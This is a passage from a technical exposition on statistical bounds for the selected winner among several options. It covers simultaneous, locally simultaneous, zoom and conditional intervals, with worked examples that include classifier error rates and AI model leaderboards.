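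Fuentes and colleagues instead calculate the coverage of the whole interval directly. They assume independent normal errors with equal standard errors. If the interval for the winner's value runs from c standard errors below the estimate to d above it, its lowest possible coverage is

Φ(c)^m − Φ(−d)^m

and this minimum occurs when all the options are equally good. The formula holds only if d is above a certain threshold, and ignoring that condition leads to trouble. The second term is tiny for any reasonable m, so the formula seems to allow the favourable side to shrink almost to nothing. With ten options, c = 2.57 and d = 0.5, it still gives 95%. But if one option is a clear leader, it wins every time, its error is an ordinary one, and the interval covers its true value only 69% of the time. To be safe against a clear leader, d has to be at least 1.70 in this example.

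Fuentes and colleagues compare the actual coverage of several nominal 95% intervals for the best-looking of six options. The last column is for the Bonferroni interval, which corrects both sides for all six options.

| True values of the six options, in standard errors | Ordinary | Venter | Fuentes and colleagues | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 85.9% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| Neighbours 0.5 apart | 89.6% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 97.9% |
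| Neighbours 1 apart | 93.3% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Neighbours 2 apart | 94.9% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Two tied leaders, 3 ahead of the other four | 94.2% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

Their interval comes closest to the intended 95% coverage without falling below it, and it is shorter than Venter's. The last row fits the result about two options, since the ordinary interval is nearly right when there are two tied leaders and four weak rivals.

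Benjamini and colleagues use a simpler argument that does not need normal errors, although it does need independent ones. They bound the chance of a miss on each side separately and add the two. Suppose someone selects the top s of m options. If each option's interval misses on the unfavourable side with probability a and on the favourable side with probability b, then

Pr(any selected interval misses) ≤ m × a + s × b

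For a single winner, s is 1, so the analyst corrects for all m options on the unfavourable side and for only one on the favourable side. Splitting the 5% error equally between the two sides gives a = 0.025/m and b = 0.025. Benjamini and colleagues find that giving about 45% of the error to the unfavourable side makes the interval almost as short as possible.

For ten options with independent normal errors, the margins of the nominal 95% intervals work out as follows.

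| Interval | Unfavourable side, in standard errors | Favourable side | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (invalid) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 3.92 |
| Bonferroni | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.61 |
| Benjamini and colleagues, symmetric | 2.61 | 2.61 | 5.22 |
| Fuentes and colleagues, symmetric | 2.57 | 2.57 | 5.14 |
| Benjamini and colleagues, error split equally | 2.81 | 1.96 | 4.77 |

These differences nearly disappear when we need only an upper bound on loss. If the whole 5% goes to the unfavourable side, Fuentes and colleagues' formula reduces to the critical values in the first table, and Benjamini and colleagues' formula gives almost the same correction.

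### When the errors are correlated

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that the earlier intervals designed for winners require independent estimates. The one-sided bound also allows dependent estimates, as long as c is a quantile of the largest error under the errors' actual joint distribution.

The errors in the estimates are often correlated. For example, if ten treatments share one control group, a control group that does badly by chance makes all ten look better. When all the groups are the same size and equally variable, any two estimated effects have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst who knows the correlations, or can estimate them well, can find the critical value c by simulation. The computer draws m errors with those correlations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and records the largest. It repeats this many times, perhaps 100,000,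 and c is the level that the largest error stays below in 95% of the draws.

For ten options, the critical value is 2.57 if the errors are independent, 2.45 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.1 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the errors are identical and the critical value is the ordinary 1.645. Zrnic and Fithian note that using the exact joint distribution can be a significant improvement when errors are highly correlated.

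Sometimes nobody knows how the errors are related. The union bound then gives a valid answer, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

Pr(largest zᵢ > c) ≤ Σᵢ Pr(zᵢ > c)

If each of the m options has a failure probability of α/m, these probabilities sum to α. This is the one-sided Bonferroni correction. Dunn (1961), in *Multiple comparisons among means*, used a correction of this type for intervals on comparisons chosen in advance.

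The union bound is only slightly more conservative than necessary if the errors are independent. Its critical value is 2.58 for ten options, against 2.57 under independence, and 3.89 for 1,000 options, against 3.88. It would put San Jose's lower limit at $2,559 instead of $2,571. The union bound is more conservative when the errors have strong positive correlations, because it treats ten near-copies of one option as ten separate chances to be lucky. The independent critical value is safe to use without checking for independence if the errors are normal and have no negative correlations. With negative correlations the largest error can be slightly larger, but the union bound still holds.

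The shares of α don't have to be equal, but the analyst must fix them before seeing the data. Unequal shares help when the number of options isn't known in advance. *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (Tavory and Cohen, 2026) considers a computer search that tries one set of training settings for a machine-learning model after another and may stop at any point. The settings tried at step t get a share wₜ of α, and the shares add up to at most 1 even if the search never ends. The bound then holds for whichever settings the search returns. If wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), the settings tried at step 20 get 1/420 of the 5%, and their critical value under normal errors is about 3.7. It would be 2.81 if the analyst had committed to 20 tries at the start and split α equally among them.

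### Losses between 0 and 1

Some losses have natural limits. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, has a loss of 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right, so its true loss is its error rate. Bounds for such losses require only that each case's loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the n test cases are independent draws from the population of interest, so they don't need the normal approximation.

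The general method is due to Chernoff. Take a fixed option with true loss q, and ask how likely its average loss L over n cases is to be as low as some y below q. For any positive number s, L is at most y exactly when exp(−snL) is at least exp(−sny). A positive quantity exceeds a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level (Markov's inequality), so

Pr(L ≤ y) ≤ exp(sny) × average of exp(−snL)

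Among all losses between 0 and 1 with an average of q, the ones that are always exactly 0 or 1 make the last factor largest. For them it is (1 − q + q exp(−s))^n. Choosing the s that makes the right-hand side smallest gives

Pr(L ≤ y) ≤ exp(−n × kl(y, q))

where

kl(y, q) = y log(y/q) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence kl(y, q) measures how far apart two error rates y and q are. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they separate. The upper bound for the chosen option is the largest q for which n × kl(Lₖ, q) is at most log(m/α). Dividing α by m applies the union bound again. Tavory and Cohen prove the corresponding lower bound for a score between 0 and 1.

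Hoeffding's bound is simpler and looser. It follows from the fact that kl(y, q) is never less than 2(q − y)², and it gives

ℓₖ ≤ Lₖ + √(log(m/α) / 2n)

Suppose a hospital tests 20 classifiers on the same 2,000 cases and picks the one with the fewest errors, 200 (10%). Difficult cases probably cause errors in several classifiers at once, so the 20 error rates are correlated in some unknown way. The union bound holds however they are correlated. With m/α = 20/0.05 = 400, whose natural logarithm is 5.99, Hoeffding's margin is the square root of 5.99/4,000, or 3.9 percentage points. The table compares four 95% upper bounds on the chosen classifier's true error rate.

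| Method | Ignoring the choice among 20 | Corrected for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| Chernoff–KL | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Exact binomial calculation | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| Normal approximation | 11.1% | 11.9% |

In this example, switching from Hoeffding to KL lowers the corrected bound by 1.4 points, while correcting for the choice among 20 raises the KL bound by only 0.8. Hoeffding's bound is loose because it allows for a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for a loss between 0 and 1. That is right for an error rate near 50%, but at 10% the standard deviation is only 0.3. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly tighter bound than KL, but it works only when every loss is 0 or 1. The KL bound also covers losses in between, such as a score for how badly each case went.

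The normal approximation looks fine here because 200 errors are plenty, but it gives too low a bound when errors are few. With 2 errors in 200 cases, the corrected normal bound is 3.0% and the exact one is about 5.0%. With no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal bound is 0%, which is absurd.

The KL bound is also at its best when the winner makes no errors. After a perfect score on 2,000 cases, the KL bound for the winner among 20 is 0.30%, while Hoeffding's is 3.9%. No valid method can give a lower figure at the same error probability of α/m, because a classifier with a true error rate of q gets every case right with probability (1 − q)^n. A valid bound may exclude q only when that probability is at most α/m, and the KL bound excludes exactly those rates. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) applies similar reasoning to other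 samples of bounded observations. It constructs independent distributions that share one mean and make the observed data fairly likely, so any valid bound must allow for that mean.

All these calculations require that the classifiers were fixed before anyone scored them on the test cases. If a developer looks at the test results, adjusts the best classifier and tests it again on the same 2,000 cases, the new classifier depends on the errors in those cases. Counting it as a twenty-first option doesn't make the bound valid, because a different set of test cases would have produced a different twenty-first classifier. The developer needs either fresh cases or a list, made in advance, of every classifier the procedure could have produced, with m equal to the length of that list. The list can be long, because the bound depends on m only through its logarithm. With a million possible classifiers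 and the same 10% error rate on 2,000 cases, the KL bound is 14.3%.

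## Correcting only for the options that could have won

The simultaneous bound corrects for every option in the comparison, including those that never had a chance of winning. A district comparing five reading programmes needs a critical value of 2.32. Adding 95 useless programmes to the trial raises the critical value to 3.28 and widens the margin on the winner by 41%, although the winner's estimate is no more inflated than before.

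Correcting only for the options that came close to winning isn't valid without some allowance for error in the estimates. A winner stands out most when its own error is unusually large, so this method shrinks the correction just when the winner's estimate is most optimistic. If no rival came close, the analyst counts only the winner and gets the ordinary, uncorrected bound.

### Intervals that hold only for the selected options

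Benjamini and colleagues use a smaller margin by guaranteeing coverage only for the selected options. They limit the probability that at least one of the selected options' intervals misses its true value, and they call this coverage "simultaneous over the selected". It is stricter than controlling the false coverage rate, the average share of reported intervals that miss. Suppose a laboratory picks the ten most promising drug molecules out of hundreds and later takes two of them into further experiments. A low average miss rate among the ten doesn't guarantee a low miss rate for those two. But if all ten intervals hold together with 95% probability, the intervals for the two also hold with at least that probability, however the laboratory chooses them.

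Their result that the ordinary two-sided interval needs no correction when there are only two options has a short proof. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors and the interval extends c on each side of the winner's estimate, it covers the true value when option 1 wins and e₁ is small (at most c in size), or when option 2 wins and e₂ is small. The pair (−e₂, −e₁) is as likely as (e₁, e₂) when the errors are symmetric and interchangeable. Replacing (e₁, e₂) with (−e₂, −e₁) turns every case in which option 2 wins with a small e₂ into one in which option 1 loses with a small e₁. Together with the cases in which option 1 wins with a small e₁, these are all the cases in which e₁ is small. The coverage is therefore exactly that of an ordinary interval, whatever the gap between the true values.

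With more options, their method gives a smaller margin only on the favourable side, which doesn't help someone bounding a loss. The margins also depend only on the number of options, so 95 useless programmes widen the interval as much as 95 good ones would.

*On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* questions whether this is a separate goal. It proves that any unconditional method with this property can be extended to any other selection, with intervals no wider for the options that both selections include. The construction of Benjamini and colleagues fits this view, because it builds intervals that hold simultaneously for all the options and makes the intervals for unselected options infinitely long.

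### Locally simultaneous inference

Zrnic and Fithian (2022), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, use the data to determine how many options to correct for. They split the permitted error α into a small part ν for ruling options out and the remainder α − ν for the interval. In their experiments ν is a tenth of α, so for a 95% interval ν is 0.5% and the remainder is 4.5%.

Suppose the standard errors are all equal, and let their common value be the unit of measurement. Let q be the level that the largest of the m absolute errors exceeds with probability ν. The argument applies when no absolute error exceeds q.

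An option whose true value is more than 2q below the best cannot win, because its estimate would be lower even if it were q too high and the best option's were q too low. The remaining options are the contenders. Their list depends only on the true values, so it is fixed before anyone sees the data, and an ordinary simultaneous correction over it is valid.

The analyst doesn't know the list, but can find a longer one that contains it. The winner's estimate is at most q above the best true value. A contender's true value is at most 2q below the best, and its estimate is at most q below that. Every contender therefore satisfies

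Xᵢ ≥ Xₖ − 4q

The analyst counts the options that satisfy this condition and uses the critical value for that many, at error level α − ν. Correcting for too many options only makes the interval wider. The interval fails only if some error exceeds q, which has probability ν, or one of the contenders' intervals misses, which has probability at most α − ν, so it fails with probability at most α.

The method's interval can be slightly wider than the ordinary simultaneous interval when it rules out no options, because it has already used ν of the allowed error probability. Zrnic and Fithian prove that the analyst may compute both critical values and use the smaller, so the refined interval is never wider than the simultaneous one. When the winner has no plausible rival, the two-sided margin is 2.00 standard errors instead of the uncorrected 1.96.

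The cut-off of 4q is cautious. With five options and ν at 0.5%, q is 3.29, so an option must trail by 13.2 standard errors before the analyst can ignore it. Analysis tailored to the problem can lower the cut-off. For two options with independent errors, Zrnic and Fithian work with the difference between the estimates instead of the two errors separately. The analyst can then ignore the rival at a gap of 7.9 standard errors, compared with 12.1 under the general rule. They leave open how best to choose the set of plausible outcomes on which the cut-off depends.

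The same reasoning applies when someone reports every option whose estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, such as all programmes with a gain above 5 points. The analyst then corrects for the options above the threshold and those at most 2q below it.

### The zoom correction

In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian avoid splitting the error. Their zoom correction starts from a test of a complete guess at the true values. Suppose someone proposes values v₁ to vₘ, with the best of them equal to vₜ, and let Δᵢ = vₜ − vᵢ be the amount by which option i falls short. The test accepts the guess if every estimate is close enough to its proposed value:

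|Xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ max(r, Δᵢ/2) for every option i

The active radius r is the smallest value for which a correct guess passes with probability at least 1 − α. An option that falls short of the best by more than 2r has a tolerance wider than r, and Zrnic and Fithian call it inactive. Its estimate rarely exceeds that tolerance, so it uses up little of the permitted error, leaving more for the options near the top. If all the proposed values are equal, every option is active and r is the ordinary simultaneous margin. If one option is far ahead, r is close to 1.96.

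Dividing Δᵢ by 2 ensures that an inactive option cannot win when the test accepts. In that case, the inactive option's estimate is at most the midpoint between its true value and that of the best option, and the best option's estimate is above that midpoint.

An analyst who knows how the errors are related can compute the active radius by simulation. The computer repeatedly draws a set of errors, ignores any error smaller than half of its option's shortfall, and records the largest that remains. The active radius is the 1 − α quantile of the recorded values.

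To get an interval, the analyst inverts the test, keeping every guess at the true values that the test does not reject. The set of kept guesses contains the true values with probability 1 − α, because that is the probability that the test does not reject them. The interval for the winner consists of all the values that the kept guesses assign to it.

There are infinitely many guesses to check, but for each candidate value t of the winner only one matters, the guess that makes its rivals as strong as the data allow. A rival's value can exceed its estimate by at most half of its shortfall, unless the rival is close enough to be active. Solving for the strongest value gives

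vⱼ = min(⅔Xⱼ + ⅓t, t)

A candidate value t belongs to the interval exactly when |Xₖ − t| is no larger than the active radius for t. The analyst can check a grid of t values within the simultaneous margin of Xₖ.

The interval extends further on the unfavourable side because the winner faces more competition if its true value is low. If that value is well below its estimate, its rivals are closer to it than they appear, and any of them might have won, but if it is above the estimate, they are further away.

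When two options have estimates 6 standard errors apart, the lower margin is 2.24 standard errors, the full union-bound correction for two options. A value that far below the winner's estimate is only 3.76 standard errors above the rival's, so the rival is still active. The upper margin is 2.03 standard errors, because a value that far above the winner's estimate is 8.03 above the rival's, and there the rival accounts for only 0.7 percentage points of the permitted 5% error.

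### Five options, step by step

A simpler version of the method needs no grid search and makes no assumption about how the errors are related. It starts with the union bound over all the options and removes them one at a time, weakest first. For the unfavourable margin, Zrnic and Fithian remove an option when it trails the winner by more than four times the current radius. If the winner's true value is one radius below its estimate, such an option still trails that value by more than three radii. The option's tolerance in the test is a third of that distance, so it exceeds one radius, which is the condition for the option to be inactive.

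Suppose the estimates trail the leader's by 0, 0.5, 20, 20 and 20 standard errors, the zero being the leader itself.

| Options counted | Radius, in standard errors | Four radii | Distance of the weakest option | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.58 | 10.3 | 20 | Remove it |
| 4 | 2.50 | 10.0 | 20 | Remove it |
| 3 | 2.39 | 9.6 | 20 | Remove it |
| 2 | 2.24 | 9.0 | 0.5 | Stop |

Each removal also reduces the permitted error by the chance that the removed option breaks its tolerance, which here is less than one in a hundred million. The final margin is 2.24 standard errors, compared with 2.58 for the full correction and 1.96 for the ordinary interval.

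If the three weak options trailed by 8 standard errors instead of 20, the algorithm would stop at the first step and the margin would stay at 2.58. Yet an option whose true value is 8 standard errors below a rival's has the higher estimate less than once in a hundred million repetitions. The method is so strict because it allows for the possibility that the winner's lead may be inflated and its rivals' estimates may be too low at the same time.

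Few social trials have leads that large. Given the unequal standard errors of the JOBSTART sites, the zoom correction could exclude the Phoenix site only if San Jose led it by about $17,800. San Jose leads by only $7,900, and no other site is closer to being excluded, so the zoom interval for San Jose is the same as the simultaneous one.

The method helps more with large samples, because standard errors shrink and a fixed gap between options then spans more of them. In the earlier example of 20 classifiers, the best has a 10% error rate on the test cases. With 2,000 test cases, four radii are about 8 percentage points, so the method ignores only classifiers with error rates above about 18%. With 200,000 cases, it can ignore those more than about 0.8 points worse than the best.

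Berman and colleagues use a much more lenient rule. They remove any option that trails the winner by more than √(log n) standard errors of the difference, where n is the size of the smallest group, and then choose a critical value based on the number of options left. With 1,000 people in each group, the threshold is 2.6 standard errors of the difference, or about 3.7 standard errors of a single estimate. They prove that, as the groups grow, the remaining options are almost certain to be exactly those tied for best. The proof assumes that the true gaps stay fixed as the groups grow, so it doesn't cover near ties, where the gaps remain comparable to the standard error. The zoom guarantee holds at every sample size for which the error distribution is right.

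### One-sided versions

The radii in the worked example are two-sided, so the small difference between 2.24 and 2.32, the one-sided simultaneous critical value for five options, does not measure the saving. The table compares the margins for the same five options using the union bound, which raises the one-sided simultaneous value to 2.33.

| Method | Two-sided 95%, unfavourable side | Two-sided 95%, favourable side | One-sided 95% |
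|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no correction) | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.645 |
| Simultaneous, all five options | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Simultaneous over the selected | 2.58 | 1.96 | 2.33 |
| Locally simultaneous | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Zoom | 2.24 | 2.24 | none published |

Zrnic and Fithian prove the zoom correction only for two-sided intervals. The lower end of a zoom interval is a valid lower limit on value, but the interval uses part of its 5% error probability for the upper end.

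Locally simultaneous inference has a one-sided form. The main theorem of Zrnic and Fithian requires only that the intervals never shrink when the analyst corrects for more options, and one-sided bounds meet that condition. For normal errors, the upper bound on the chosen option's loss is Lₖ + cσₖ, where c is the one-sided critical value for the remaining options at error level α − ν. In the example, c is 2.00, lower than the zoom method's 2.24, although the zoom method is better for two-sided intervals. The locally simultaneous bound is therefore the better choice here when only an upper bound on loss is needed.

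Another of their theorems covers losses between 0 and 1, however the errors are related. In the example of 20 classifiers tested on 2,000 cases, suppose that 15 have error rates above 30%. Hoeffding's inequality puts the cut-off 19 percentage points above the winner's 10%, at 29%, so the analyst can ignore those 15 and correct for five. The KL bound on the winner's true error rate is then 12.2%, compared with 12.5% when correcting for all 20 and 11.7% when ignoring the selection.

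The same paper also applies the idea to machine learning, where a program picks the prediction rule with the lowest average loss from a collection that may be infinite. The usual upper bound on that rule's true loss adds a penalty for the complexity of the whole collection. Zrnic and Fithian show that it is enough to add a penalty for the complexity of only the rules that did nearly as well. Their bound is one-sided, as a cautious user wants, but its constants are large. With 2,000 cases and the same split of the 5% error, the term for random error alone is 5.6 percentage points, more than the whole Hoeffding margin of 3.9 for the best of 20 classifiers. The bound is useful for very large collections, where a correction based on the number of rules doesn't help.

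*Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) also gives one-sided lower bounds on the accuracy of a selected prediction model, by resampling the test data. Because these bounds hold for any way of selecting the model, they have to correct for all the candidates, including those with no real chance of being best.

Both data-driven methods in the table also widen the favourable side, although the chosen option's estimate is rarely too low. Zrnic and Fithian note that intervals designed for winners can leave that side uncorrected, and they call combining the two ideas a valuable direction for further work.

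### Experiments

Zrnic and Fithian simulated comparisons of 10, 100 and 1,000 options whose true values follow a smooth curve with one peak, so adding options mostly adds worse ones. They compared the median widths of 90% intervals over 100 simulated datasets. Simultaneous intervals widened as the number of options increased, while locally simultaneous intervals hardly changed. Conditional intervals, which guarantee coverage separately for each possible winner, became very wide when the peak was flat and many options were close to the best.

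They then replaced the normal errors with bounded, sometimes lopsided ones. The conditional methods rely on a normal approximation, and their coverage fell further below 90% as more options came close to the top. The simultaneous and locally simultaneous intervals used bounds that hold for any distribution on the same range. Their coverage stayed at 90% or more, usually above it, but they were much wider.

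For normal errors, the hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues, a compromise between conditional and simultaneous inference, is a strong competitor to the locally simultaneous method. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared the two on independent normal estimates and found that the locally simultaneous intervals were wider on average in every setting tested.

Zrnic and Fithian compared the zoom correction with locally simultaneous and hybrid intervals in simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 options. Some options tied for best, and all the others were either four or eight simultaneous margins behind. The errors were independent or had a correlation of 0.5. The zoom intervals were never wider than the locally simultaneous ones, and were much narrower when the losers were four margins behind, which is roughly where the older method is most cautious. Hybrid intervals were about as wide as zoom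 intervals, but wider when there were many options. The step-down algorithm and the grid search gave almost the same widths for independent errors. With strongly correlated errors, the grid search gave narrower intervals because it uses the correlations and the step-down algorithm does not.

The simulation design suits a method that ignores options far behind the winner. With independent errors, four simultaneous margins equal 10 standard errors for 10 options and more than 15 for 1,000. The simulations include no options that trail by three or five standard errors, as many of the losers in a modest trial would.

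Both papers also use temperature records from 1999 to 2018. The time series has one reading a day, at noon, and the map has a grid of 2,048 locations. The winners are the warmest and coldest days of the year and the warmest and coldest places on the grid. There are only 20 yearly observations, so the analysts estimated the correlations from the previous 20 years. The zoom intervals were consistently narrower than the locally simultaneous ones. They were about as narrow as the hybrid intervals except for the warmest location, where they were somewhat wider. The conditional intervals were very wide for the extreme days, because many other days are nearly as extreme, and the narrowest of all for the extreme locations.

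Leaderboards of AI models are harder for the conditional and hybrid methods, because the scores depend on one another in ways that are difficult to describe. Zrnic and Fithian analyzed the accuracies of image classifiers from the TorchVision software library, all tested on the same ImageNet photographs, and 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed language models and choose the better one. They used the union bound throughout. The zoom correction gave much narrower intervals for the best model's score than the full union bound in all four comparisons. Locally simultaneous inference helped noticeably in three of them but helped little with the models' win rates.

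### Which option is truly best

The same test gives a confidence set for the best option, which is a list of options that contains it with a stated probability. Zrnic and Fithian show that the list consists of every option whose estimate differs from the winner's by at most twice the unfavourable margin of the winner's interval. If several options tie for best, the list contains all of them with that probability. The table gives the number of models on each leaderboard's list at 90% confidence.

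| Leaderboard and measure | Full union bound | Zoom correction |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, correct first guess | 3 | 3 |
| ImageNet, correct answer among five guesses | 4 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, share of comparisons won | 9 | 6 |
| Chatbot Arena, Bradley–Terry score | 2 | 1 |

A Bradley–Terry score measures a model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. By that measure, the zoom list contained only ChatGPT-4o, while the union bound could not exclude an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The win-rate lists were longer and included a version of GPT-3.5, an old model by then. A plain win rate does not adjust for the opponents a model faced, so the model with the highest win rate may not be the strongest.

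An analyst who only wants to know which option is best can do better by comparing the options directly. *Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) gives a short proof for one such method, which keeps an option unless some rival beats it by more than c standard errors of the difference between them. No rival is truly better than the best option, so a rival can appear to beat it only through error. If c is the 95% quantile of the largest of these errors, the method keeps the best option with at least 95% probability.

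With five independent options and equal standard errors, this rule removes any option that trails the winner by more than about 3.1 standard errors. The simultaneous list keeps options up to 5.2 standard errors behind, and the zoom list in the worked example keeps those up to 4.5 behind. Direct comparison helps even more when the options share much of their error. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same cases, and their estimated error rates each have a standard error of 0.67 percentage points and are correlated at 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.42 points, compared with 0.95 if the tests were independent.

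*Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025) also tests each option in turn and keeps those it cannot reject. It allows for ties. When several options tie, a list can contain each of them with 95% probability and still omit at least one more than 5% of the time, so coverage has to be defined carefully. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also allows for ties, and is designed for candidates whose errors can be highly correlated, such as machine-learning models trained on the same data.

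If the list has one member, we may also want to know how far ahead it is. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (2025) gives a lower limit on the selected options' true lead over all the others when the errors are normal with any known correlations. The limit holds conditional on which options the data selected. A limit above zero confirms that the winner is truly the best.

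### Other targets and the link to the hybrid method

The zoom interval for the winner also covers the value of the best option, vₜ, as long as the method treats all the options alike. This is useful when it's unclear which of the two values matters. The favourable side needs a correction here because vₜ can be higher than the chosen option's value, and the interval has to cover it too.

To construct jointly valid intervals for the k best-looking options, the analyst measures each option's gap from the k-th best estimate and runs the same step-down algorithm. In the five-option example, the intervals for the top two are then jointly valid with a margin of 2.24, the same margin as for the winner alone.

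The basic zoom interval uses one margin for all options, so it is wider than necessary when the winner has a small standard error. Zrnic and Fithian therefore give a version whose margins are proportional to the standard errors. This version requires a longer search, because the analyst must also try each option as the possible best one.

If a chooser switches to another option after seeing the data, the interval is still valid but less useful. In the example, the interval for the option that trails by 0.5 extends 2.7 standard errors below the estimate and 2.2 above. For an option that trails by 20, it extends 22 below and 7 above. Locally simultaneous inference gives no information about options outside its list. The ordinary simultaneous bound treats all options equally, and Zrnic and Fithian regard it as more robust when readers can't see how a researcher made the choice.

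All these methods guarantee only unconditional coverage, which is why Neufeld and colleagues set them aside.

The hybrid method starts from a simultaneous interval for every option and then corrects for which one won. It is weak with many options because the first step includes those that had no real chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian, following a suggestion from Isaiah Andrews, propose replacing that step with the zoom correction. They expect the combination to be better than the usual hybrid method when the errors are normal with known correlations, but they report no experiments with it.

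## Bounds conditional on which option won, and the hybrid method

Conditional coverage counts only the cases in which one particular option won, and none of the bounds so far guarantees it. Andrews and colleagues construct a bound that does, by working out how the winner's estimate is distributed in those cases. With independent errors, the bound depends on the winner's lead over the runner-up and not on the number of other options. It is almost as tight as an uncorrected bound when the lead is clear, but too loose to be useful when the top two options nearly tie. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid of this bound and the simultaneous one for most purposes.

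### How winning changes the distribution of an estimate

Suppose the errors are independent, and let u be the runner-up's estimate. Option k wins only if Xₖ is above u. Among repetitions where option k wins and the runner-up's estimate is u, Xₖ has a truncated normal distribution, which is its usual normal distribution with everything below u removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1.

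The conditional method holds u fixed because, as Neufeld and colleagues explain, the cut-off otherwise varies between repetitions in a way that depends on the rivals' unknown true values. With u fixed, vₖ is the only unknown left. A bound that holds 95% of the time for every value of u also does so on average over u, so it has the right coverage given that option k won.

For a candidate true value v, let T(v) be the chance that the winner's estimate would be at least as high as the one observed, given that it had to exceed u:

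T(v) = [1 − Φ((Xₖ − v)/σₖ)] / [1 − Φ((u − v)/σₖ)]

T(v) rises with v, because a better option produces high estimates more often. At the true value vₖ, T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like a p-value when the null hypothesis is true. For any probability p, B(p) is the value of v at which T(v) equals p. B(p) is above the true value exactly when T(vₖ) is below p, which happens with probability p.

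Andrews and colleagues call B(p) a quantile-unbiased estimator. B(0.5) is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it can replace the winner's inflated estimate. B(0.05) is too high only 5% of the time, which makes it a 95% lower bound on the chosen option's value. The same estimator therefore gives an upper bound on loss:

ℓₖ ≤ −B(α)

This holds with probability 1 − α whichever option won. For a two-sided 95% interval, the limits are B(0.025) and B(0.975).

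If coverage must hold conditional on which option won, there is little room to improve the bound. Andrews and colleagues prove that no other estimator with the same conditional chance of being too high has a lower average penalty, for any penalty that never falls as the estimate moves further from the truth. A very loose bound is therefore due to the requirement of conditional coverage.

### An example with two options

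Suppose two options have independent estimates, each with a standard error of 1, and the winner's estimate is 2. The ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound is 2 − 1.645 = 0.36. The simultaneous bound for two options is 2 − 1.95 = 0.05. Neither bound depends on the runner-up's estimate.

The conditional bound depends on the runner-up's estimate. If the winner's estimate is 2 and the runner-up's is 0, then for a candidate true value of 0.06, the chance of an estimate above 2 is 2.6% and the chance of one above 0 is 52.4%. The ratio is 5%, so the bound is 0.06. If the runner-up's estimate is −2 instead, the winner would almost certainly have exceeded it. For a candidate value of 0.35, the chance of an estimate above 2 is 4.9% and the chance of one above −2 is 99.1%. The ratio is again 5%, so the bound is 0.35, almost the same as the ordinary bound.

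If the runner-up's estimate is 1.9, only 0.1 behind, the bound is about −28.

An option with a true value of −28 would almost never produce an estimate of 2. But if its estimate did exceed 1.9, it would do so by a tiny amount, as the winner's did here. Once we condition on the win, the only evidence left is the size of the lead, and a narrow win is typical of a very bad option that was extremely lucky. The corrected estimate, B(0.5), is about −4.8 in this case.

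The margin for a narrow win follows a simple rule. Far out in the tail of a normal distribution, the amount by which a draw exceeds a cut-off is roughly exponential, so the chance of exceeding u by at least d standard errors is about

exp(−d × (u − v)/σₖ)

Setting this to 5% gives a distance of about 3.0/d, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. With a lead of 0.1 standard errors, the lower bound is about 30 standard errors below the estimate, and with a lead of 0.01 it is about 300 below.

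### Why the expected length is infinite

Near ties are common enough to make the average margin infinite. If the two options are equally good, the lead is less than 0.1 standard errors in about 6% of repetitions and less than 0.05 in about 3%. Each time the lead halves, the chance of a lead that small also halves, but the margin doubles. Each halving therefore adds about the same amount to the average margin (about 1.2 standard errors here), and there are infinitely many halvings.

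Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that conditional intervals of this kind have infinite expected length. The 2025 result on exceptional groups mentioned earlier applies to every interval with exact conditional coverage, so a different construction with that coverage would not avoid the problem. The median length is finite, so Andrews and colleagues report medians in their simulations.

Neufeld and colleagues describe choosing the winner as using some of the information in the data, which leaves only the remainder for an interval that conditions on the choice. Nearly all of the information remains when the winner has a wide lead, but almost none may remain when there is a near tie. They acknowledge that unconditional coverage may be the more realistic aim when conditioning loses too much information.

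### When the estimates are correlated

If the errors are correlated, the cut-off is no longer just the runner-up's estimate, because the estimates tend to move together. Andrews and colleagues derive the right limits from a 2016 result by Lee, Sun, Sun and Taylor on inference after the lasso, which uses the data to choose the variables in a regression.

For each rival j, let bⱼ be the covariance of Xⱼ and Xₖ divided by the variance of Xₖ. It measures how far the rival's estimate moves, on average, when the winner's rises by one unit. The remainder,

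Zⱼ = Xⱼ − bⱼXₖ

is independent of Xₖ, so we can hold it fixed. Option k beats rival j when Xₖ is at least Zⱼ + bⱼXₖ, or

(1 − bⱼ) × Xₖ ≥ Zⱼ

If bⱼ is below 1, dividing by 1 − bⱼ gives a lower limit on Xₖ of Zⱼ/(1 − bⱼ). If bⱼ is above 1, 1 − bⱼ is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and the same expression is an upper limit. If bⱼ equals 1, rival j imposes no limit. The winner's estimate therefore has a normal distribution cut off below at the largest lower limit and above at the smallest upper limit.

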